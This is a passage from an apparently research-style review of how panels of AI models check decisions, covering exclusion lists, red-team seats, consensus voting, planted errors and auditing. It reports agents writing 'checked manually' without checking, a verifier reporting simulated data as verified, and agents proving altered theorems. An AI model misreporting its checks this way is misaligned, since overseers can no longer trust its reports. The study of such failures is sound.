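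Hirt and Castellan (1988) offered a partly different explanation, in which people may have counted a missing cause under a related branch that was still there, such as an ignition fault under the battery. Either way, the experiment supports keeping rejected causes in view. It also suggests that a tidy list can make people think it is complete.

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested ways to make people weigh evidence more fairly. Students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one favourable to their view and one unfavourable. They tended to find the favourable study more convincing, and asking them to be objective and unbiased didn't help. The bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. An exclusion list could prompt a similar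 question about each entry, such as whether the panel would have accepted this graph as evidence if it had shown a high load.

The best-known procedure built around rejected explanations is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and all the important evidence, then marks in a grid whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Because the aim is to disprove hypotheses, the analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. The analyst then asks how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading. In the slow-service case, the analyst would ask this about the load graph, because the case against the database depends on it alone.

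Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favour one's first hypothesis, but only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts who had just trained in the method were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were less accurate.

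### Reasoning by elimination

No published experiment seems to have compared model panels that keep an exclusion list with panels that don't. The written safety specification that helped the teams in the sepsis task was also a shared document, but it set a goal and did not record rejected options. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how well models handle the separate steps of using a list.

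The first step is to reject options for good reasons. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon answer multiple-choice questions by explaining which options were wrong. This worked less well than reasoning directly towards the right answer on all four sets of questions. Answers from the two approaches also matched less often than answers from repeated runs of either one.

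*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) had better results with a different form of elimination. Its method scores every option, hides the low-scoring ones, and has the model choose among the rest. This helped on eight reasoning tasks, and most on the logical ones. But the model doesn't have to explain why an option is wrong, so a reviewer has no reasons to check. Like a ban, the method also prevents an option hidden by mistake from returning.

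Both studies used models far weaker than current ones. Today's models may be much better at explaining why an option is wrong, but the old results are a good reason to test this before trusting the reasons a model lists.

If a panel mistakenly rules out the right answer, it would have to notice that none of the remaining options fits. Researchers can create the same situation by replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above". In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), this change made models substantially less accurate at multiple-choice question answering (MCQA). As the title suggests, a model may pick whichever option looks least wrong instead of deciding that one is right. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that extra training raised accuracy on such questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on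 ordinary ones. These results are older, but they suggest that a panel can't rely on noticing a poor fit to discover such a mistake.

### Checking what is there and missing what is not

A reviewer can test every entry on a list and still not notice that one is missing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* by giving models answer keys, such as lists of words that share a meaning, with deliberate mistakes. Two mid-sized Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words the researchers had added, but only 10% and 15% of the right words they had removed. The largest Qwen model found 37.5% of the removed words, but it also proposed more than five additions per key, on average, to keys that needed none.

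The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on an easier task. The model received 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", so it could find a missing entry by checking each candidate. It restored 64% of the removed words but also proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, and the difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues give a simple reason for the asymmetry. A reviewer checking an entry only has to decide whether it belongs, but to find a missing one it has to come up with an option that the model writing the list missed. An exclusion list therefore cannot show an option nobody thought of, however carefully the panel reviews it. Pooling lists from several models will help only if they overlook different things, and models that share errors may leave the same option off every list. In one of the researchers' tests, ten answers from the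 same model together contained at most 55% of the correct entries.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in judges that compare AI-written medical notes with consultation transcripts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was either an added or altered statement or a missing fact. They then measured how often each of eight versions of a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50%.

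The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered statements but between 50% and 63% on omissions. In practice, a judge sees one note at a time without a clean copy for comparison, and none of the versions was usable under those conditions. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes that had an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The judge remained unreliable when it was asked to look for missing information, when it was asked eight times, and when software rewrote its prompt.

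Changing the question raised the score on omissions from 57% to 79% on a held-out set of pairs. A model first listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked the note for each fact separately. Giving the ordinary judge a list of facts accounted for about a third of the gain, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. More reasoning raised the ordinary judge's score only to 67%.

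How the system combined those verdicts also mattered. When it averaged them, one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changed the score. When it instead flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, it caught 2.7 times as many omissions at the same false alarm rate. On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper method, which used one long prompt to list the facts and check them, caught 36.9% with a 6.2% false alarm rate, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes.

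In the slow-service case, the equivalent would be to use the system's diagram to list every component that a request passes through, then check whether the panel has considered each one. This would show if the panel had overlooked the database, which asking "did we miss anything?" probably would not. Chen and colleagues also found that models did far better when they wrote a rule as a short program and let the program produce the list. Both methods work only when a source, such as a diagram or a rule, covers all the possibilities. Neither study tested lists of possible causes, and a diagram of components won't include a cause outside the system, such as a sudden rush of customers.

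A partial inventory also has limits, because models may not make up for what it leaves out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models used a registry to check whether answers relied on rules that were no longer in force. When the researchers deleted half of the registry's links, the models recovered some of the missing information from the documents but lost about as many correct findings elsewhere.

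### Whether naming an option makes it more tempting

Listing an option to exclude it could make a model more likely to raise it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a particular word, then measured how likely they were to produce it. In nearly all of them, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. GPT-OSS-20B was the main exception. Most of these models were small or old, and any recent mention of a word might make it more likely, even without a ban.

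*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, more closely. The model had to answer questions in one word without using the obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. It used the banned word in 5% of samples when that word was an unlikely answer without the ban, and in 44% when it was a very likely one. In 27% of the cases where the ban failed, naming the word had made it more probable. More often, the ban had lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

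A model drawn towards an option the panel excluded will waste time or make an error if the exclusion was right, but it might recover the right answer if the exclusion was a mistake.

Mistaken reasoning on the list is a more serious concern. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers earlier in a conversation without marking them as wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated them, and performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding. A correct example also reduced the variety of the models' solutions, so earlier answers can narrow a search even when they are correct.

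In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing their own. Many open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. On one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing a single failed solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any of the four mathematics sets. In a separate test, the researchers labelled the failed solution as wrong, but the models they tested still lost accuracy on most tasks. In an arithmetic game, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the failed solution than solutions written from scratch were.

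An exclusion list is much shorter than a failed solution, so the effect may be smaller. But a wrong reason on the list is still an error that the reviewer reads before judging. A model that reads "load stayed below 20% from 14:00 to 15:00" may look at the graph and repeat the time zone mistake. It would be safer to ask the reviewer what the load was when the service slowed down, and show the panel's reason only after the reviewer has found the figure. Nobody seems to have tested this order with exclusion lists.

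### The nearest test of a written record

The closest experiment to an exclusion list involves a single agent. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had Gemini models keep a private checklist of their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence in it. The checklist also recorded the options they had rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. The models wrote it before reading a user's criticism and were instructed to keep well-supported work unless a specific objection held up when checked.

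In one experiment, five models received criticism of finished reports and calculations. The work was sound and the criticism mistaken in 75 trials, and the work was flawed and the criticism correct in 25.

| Method | Sound work spoiled, of 75 | Flawed work fixed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 41 | 24 |
| Checklist written after reading the criticism | 34 | 24 |
| Checklist written before reading the criticism | 9 | 23 |

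Timing accounted for most of the difference. A model that had already read the criticism tended to write a checklist that agreed with it. This supports having the panel record its reasons when it excludes an option, before anyone defends or attacks the result.

The experiment doesn't show that a list of rejected options helps, because Bui did not test that part separately. The checklist also mostly protected sound work from bad criticism, whereas an exclusion list has to help reviewers overturn a bad decision. Some of the checklist's problems could easily affect exclusion lists too. In long coding sessions, models sometimes copied an earlier mistaken complaint into a later checklist as if it were a verified fact. Written evidence helped when it pointed to a real check, such as a test run. When the models had no tools, they often wrote filler such as "checked manually", which slightly lowered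 accuracy.

Agents can also have the right evidence and fail to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that 68 of them (72%) contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. A panel that keeps an exclusion list therefore needs to assign someone to check the entries.

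It may be better not to show the list to every member. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied how models diagnose faults in cloud services, using 48,000 simulated runs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing on one explanation and failing to revise it were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. It describes a panel designed to avoid this when investigating faults in driverless mining trucks. If the person reporting a fault suggests a cause, only one model sees the suggestion, and it has to look for evidence for and against it. The others work from a neutral description of the symptoms, and one of them builds a fault tree.

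On 12 past incidents, the panel's top three explanations pointed to the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent, at about nine times the cost. In one case, the single agent followed a misleading suggestion. In another, only the model that had seen the suggestion found a fully correct explanation. Twelve incidents are too few for firm conclusions, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the suggestion. Still, a panel could treat its excluded options the same way, with one reviewer checking the recorded reasons for each exclusion while the others diagnose the fault without seeing them.

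### How many mistakes a review could recover

To illustrate what such a review might achieve, suppose a panel handles 200 cases and excludes one option in each. It excludes the right answer in 20 cases, and the other 180 exclusions are sound. Reviewers check the reasons and reopen 40% of the wrong exclusions and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Reopened | Left closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong exclusions (20) | 8 | 12 |
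| Sound exclusions (180) | 9 | 171 |

Of the 17 exclusions that the reviewers reopen, 8 (47%) are mistakes. If the panel corrects all 8, it loses 12 cases to wrong exclusions instead of 20. If everyone obeyed a ban on reopening exclusions, it would still lose all 20. Reopening the 9 correct exclusions leads to unnecessary checks, which take little time if each means looking at a graph but a lot if each means repeating a week of tests.

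Longer lists make reopening less efficient. If the panel excludes five options in each case, there are 980 sound exclusions and still only 20 wrong ones. At the same rates, the reviewers reopen 49 sound exclusions to find the same 8 mistakes, so only 14% of the exclusions they reopen are wrong. A team could limit the wasted work by reopening only exclusions that rest on a single piece of evidence, like the one based on the load graph.

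The result also depends on reviewers not repeating the panel's mistake. If most of them misread the dashboard in the same way and reopen only 10% of the wrong exclusions, they recover two cases and still make the same nine unnecessary checks. If no panel member thought of the right answer in another ten cases, reviewing the list recovers none of those.

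## Checks on a consensus from inside and outside the panel

Exclusion lists and red-team seats can both fail when the reviewers share the panel's mistake. Votes, stated confidence and discussion all come from the same models, so a team needs to know whether these signals can ever show that a consensus is wrong, or whether that takes outside evidence.

### The best case for agreement

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for trusting agreement. Its panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer won. In one experiment, Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the panel's answers were used to choose which to keep. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the chosen solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's own most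 common answer. The panel picked a correct candidate on every problem that had one. The gain was much smaller on MATH-500, where Qwen was already right on 95% of problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

When the panel answered the questions directly, its unanimous answers were more reliable than its answers overall, but their reliability depended heavily on the subject.

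| Questions | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers that are right | Wrong unanimity, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad mathematics | 53% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA, science | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu calls the last column the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. On GPQA it amounts to 6 of 198 questions. Two of the six were grading faults, in which the panel's answer was correct but worded differently from the answer key. Another was a mild error, in which all four models gave an energy per mole instead of per gram. The error was clearer on a question about a particle accelerator, where all four made the same assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions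 instead of 3,536. Liu also reports no wrong unanimity on 530 mathematics problems, although the 0.4% on MATH-500 implies about two cases.

An error rate of 3% understates the risk for a team that acts only on unanimous answers. The panel was unanimous on only 26 of the science questions, and 6 of those answers (23%) were marked wrong, or 4 (15%) without the two grading faults.

Liu gives a formula for the floor. Let a be the models' average accuracy, phi the correlation between their errors, M the number of models, and s the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/phi − 1,

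floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

The product of the terms in square brackets is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the same answer. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and phi is 0.5, so k is 1. All four are wrong on about 12% of questions (0.3 × 0.65 × 0.77 × 0.83), compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. The floor is 0.8% if s is 0.5 and 8% if s is 0.9.

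A version of the formula that allows for several common wrong answers predicted the floor to within 0.9 percentage points on average across seven sets of questions. Most of the floors are only a few points high, so an error of that size can be large in proportion. On OlympiadBench, the formula predicted 2.2% and the true figure was 4.0%. Estimating a, phi and s also requires questions with known answers, so a team without any can't use the formula.

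### Polling on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and collected 25 answers per model to each question. None of the five ways they tried of combining the answers, including majority vote and weighting by confidence, consistently improved on a single answer. On factual questions, voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80% but changed the other models' accuracy by about two points or less. On expert questions, a single answer was right 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model, and a model's majority answer was right 9% to 29% of the time.

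The sets were small, with 35 questions in the expert set and 100 in each of the others. The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept questions that leading models had failed, so results far below 50% on them are less surprising than they look.

Both findings can hold, partly because the questions allow different numbers of wrong answers. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree. If two independent models are each right 70% of the time, they are both right on 49% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. With ten equally likely wrong answers, they choose the same wrong answer on only 0.9% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Liu's mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and the models were also accurate on most of them. On questions with a fixed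 list of options, as in MMLU-Pro, 30% of the unanimous answers were wrong, which is close to what Denisov-Blanch and colleagues would predict.

They do disagree about why voting works in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit external checks that filter out wrong answers, but Liu's panel did well without any. However, their data suggest that wrong answers in mathematics vary less than the calculation above assumes. When several models got a MATH benchmark problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

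### Signals a panel can produce about itself

Models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was true. The "surprisingly popular" method uses such predictions to try to find cases where the majority is wrong. In the standard example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% say yes, but on average people expect 92% to say yes. "No" then gets 20% of the vote instead of the expected 8%, because the few who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong. The method picks "no" because it is more popular than expected, and "no" is correct.

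The method was unreliable with the language models. Reversing its recommendations gave 80% accuracy on the expert questions but did no better than chance on the other sets. The method also can't overturn a unanimous vote, because if everyone votes yes, the share of yes votes is 100%, and no prediction can be higher.

Comparing two panels doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, two panels with different prompts were both unanimous on 36 of the A/B tests and predicted the same direction every time, but neither agreed much with the real results. Someone who saw only the panels' predictions would probably have taken the match as confirmation.

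A unanimous vote can still be good evidence if a team has already measured how often such votes are right on similar items, but the team can't tell from the votes alone which ones are wrong.

### Sealed answers and fresh reviewers

Some checks use only the panel's own models but prevent them from influencing one another. With sealed first answers, each model records its verdict before seeing the others, and nobody can edit the record afterwards. If the sealed votes were three to two and the final vote is five to zero, the discussion produced the unanimity. Unless someone introduced new evidence, a team should treat the item as disputed.

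*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models reach confident agreement on false claims after talking, which is a reason to keep a sealed record of each model's answer before discussion. The study recommends testing pairs of models on known false claims before putting them in a group. Sealed answers can reveal conformity and show when discussion silenced a minority that was right, but they can't reveal shared errors, because models with the same blind spot will seal the same wrong answer. A changed vote doesn't prove conformity, since models often change their answers when asked the same question twice.

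A reviewer with fresh context sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this kind of review on the 150 planted errors also used in the later experiment on second models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh session, 28.3% when it reviewed its work once in the original session, and 22.7% when it reviewed the work again in that session. The fresh reviews made fewer unfounded comments. On F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were correct, they scored 28.6%. This was clearly better than the repeated review (21.7%), but the lead over the single review (27.1%) could be chance. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

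Fresh context also didn't seem to change which errors the model found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of errors found by either review that both found. The overlap was 52% between two fresh reviews by the same model, 60% between a fresh review and one in the original session, and 37% to 46% between a fresh Claude review and a review by another model. So a fresh reviewer is a sensible guard against a misleading discussion, but it still has its model's weaknesses.

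### Planted errors

A team can measure what its panel misses by putting known errors into the work the panel reviews. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, then gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

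Without the planted errors, nobody reading the reviews would have known about those seven. The test also showed how much the systems gained from pooling their comments, but pooling left a large number to sort through. The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

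A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 found 80% of the planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 22% of the citation errors. Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and a team that tested with only that set would have trusted its reviewers far too much.

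A panel that catches planted errors may still miss real ones, because the two may differ. If a model writes the planted errors, they may be the kind of mistake that models can easily imagine and recognise. Deleting information, as Litvak did, or reusing mistakes the panel once missed is probably a harder test. The test items also have to look like ordinary work, since a panel that can spot a test may review it more carefully.

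### Running the code and checking the proof

Executing a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. One test showed that the OpenSSL flaw ten reviewers had confirmed didn't exist. But a program can pass a test and still be wrong in ways the test doesn't cover. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 programming tasks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, *SWE-ABS* attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

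Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the reference solution that other correct solutions might lack. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

Human reviewers can find errors that a full set of automatic checks misses. *SoK* (2026), a study of a competition in which AI systems repair security flaws, manually reviewed patches that had passed all automatic validation. It found faults in 20 of 53 patches from one baseline system and 26 of 57 from another. Some of the faulty patches stopped a program from crashing but changed its behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover, such as producing the wrong colours at the edges of an image.

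In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter how many models found the proof convincing. But Lean checks the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the writer meant. One benchmark problem asked for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. Its formal version used "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2, so the statement was false. The AI system *Maestro* (2026) found this error by proving the statement false, along with 21 other faulty benchmark statements.

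A statement that differs from the intended theorem is more dangerous if it can be proved, because the checker will accept the proof. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), AI agents produced valid proofs of statements that no longer matched the intended theorems, for example by assuming something the theorem was supposed to derive. The project relied on human review to catch this. In Epoch AI's benchmark of open conjectures, a separate program checks each proof, and a mathematician has reviewed the statements that AI translated into Lean.

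Formal checking can also take a lot of work. For *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) spent about 500 hours supervising an AI agent that wrote some 30,000 lines of Lean for one area of statistics. Many of the judgments panels make, such as whether a research plan is sensible, have no formal statement to prove.

### Experts on a random sample

Where no test or proof exists, a team can have experts check a random sample of the panel's unanimous verdicts. The sample should include approvals that nobody has questioned, since the team would otherwise never examine them. The experts should reach their own answers before seeing the panel's.

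Such a comparison can expose mistakes that models agree on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 verdicts on which a cheaper specialised model was confident and wrong. Three language model judges repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. People had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity is a poor explanation for the 17 items on which the human raters were unanimous, including all 12 from a set of medical questions rated by physicians.

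The sample has to be fairly large. As in the product-label study, 100 unanimous verdicts without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and 300 lower that limit to about 1%. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out a related problem with measuring detection. If 2% of items have defects, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

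One solution is to check suspicious verdicts more often and correct for this afterwards. A team might check one in five of the unanimous verdicts whose sealed votes were split, and one in a hundred of the other unanimous verdicts. Each error found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate, and each error found in the second counts as a hundred. Sampling lets the team estimate how often the panel is wrong, but most of the wrong verdicts will go unchecked.

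Experts also miss errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. Several noted that the AI reviewers had examined the code and found problems that the human reviewers missed. One described a bias in a calculation that no one could have found from the manuscript alone. Experts who audit a panel therefore need access to the same files and tools as the panel.

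### Who audits the auditor?

Using a model to audit the panel raises the objection that another model should audit the auditor, and so on without end. The objection is sound when every auditor is another model giving its opinion. Suppose two auditors each miss 40% of the panel's unanimous errors. If their misses were unrelated, 16% of the errors would escape both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 28% escape both, and each further auditor catches fewer new errors. Agreement between auditors isn't reassuring by itself either, because, as Jarmak notes, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

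A team needs to know an auditor's detection and false alarm rates, which it can measure on items with known answers. It then doesn't need a second auditor to check every verdict. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers checked all 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 randomly chosen papers to see how many were real, and planted 90 mistakes in other papers to see how many it would find. The chain of auditors ends with these known answers, which come from people or from how the researchers built the items.

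The known answers can be wrong, as the two grading faults in Liu's science questions show. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand. The measured rates may also stop applying when a developer updates the model or the work changes. Adding layers of auditing therefore doesn't produce certainty, but each measurement gives an estimate of how many errors get through, and a team can use it to decide whether another layer is worth adding. People can also check a set of known answers once and reuse it for many auditors, which takes much less work than reviewing every verdict.

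### A trial of the two remedies

The same method could show whether red-team seats and exclusion lists work. A trial would test every combination of the two, because a list might help only if someone is assigned to challenge it.

| | No exclusion list | Exclusion list |
|---|---|---|
| **No red-team seat** | Four ordinary reviewers with a plain summary of the decision | Four ordinary reviewers with the rejected options and the reasons |
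| **Red-team seat** | Three ordinary reviewers and one told to look for errors, with the plain summary | Three ordinary reviewers and one told to look for errors, with the rejected options and the reasons |

Researchers would run all four versions with copies of one model, with different models from one family, and with models from several families. Comparing the three would separate the benefit of adding any different model from the benefit of adding another developer's model. In panels of different models, each model should play the red team equally often, so that the effect of the role isn't confused with the skill of the model playing it.

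Every version should have the same computing budget per item, and a version that needs less should use the remainder for more ordinary reviews. Otherwise a remedy might perform better only because it included more reviewing. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) illustrates the problem. Solving a mathematics problem took an average of 668 tokens without review, 2,207 with a review by the same model, and 3,511 with a review by a model from another family.

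Tanveer's experiment is worth copying in other ways. One model solved 100 problems once, and every reviewer judged the same solutions. The model's review of its own work caught 85% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the outside reviewer, so it would have looked better if the experiment had measured only detection. But it also rejected 35% of the right answers. The outside reviewer rejected just 2% of them and was the only reviewer that clearly improved the final answers, from 52% correct to 64%.

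The items should include flawed work and matching sound work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) used pairs of correct and buggy programs, audited their labels, and settled its design and analysis before the main run. Programs would suit the test of the red-team seat, but testing the exclusion list requires decisions with several rival options, such as diagnosing simulated faults with a known cause. In half of the flawed cases, the list should include the true cause with a mistaken reason for rejecting it, and in the other half it should omit the true cause. If the list works by exposing bad reasons, it should help only in the first half.

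All the reviewers should seal their first answers. The main results would be the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the share of unanimous approvals that are wrong. Every version judges the same items, so a comparison between two versions depends on the items where they differ. Suppose that, out of 100 flawed items, the red-team seat catches 12 that the ordinary panel misses and misses 5 that the ordinary panel catches. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. With 400 flawed items and the same rates, the counts would be 48 and 20, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Testing whether the two remedies strengthen each other would take about four times as many items as detecting an effect of the same size from one remedy.

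If a panel with the red-team seat catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms, the researchers should also compare it with an ordinary panel that requires fewer objections to block an item. If the ordinary panel catches as many flaws with no more false alarms, changing the voting rule works at least as well as assigning the role.
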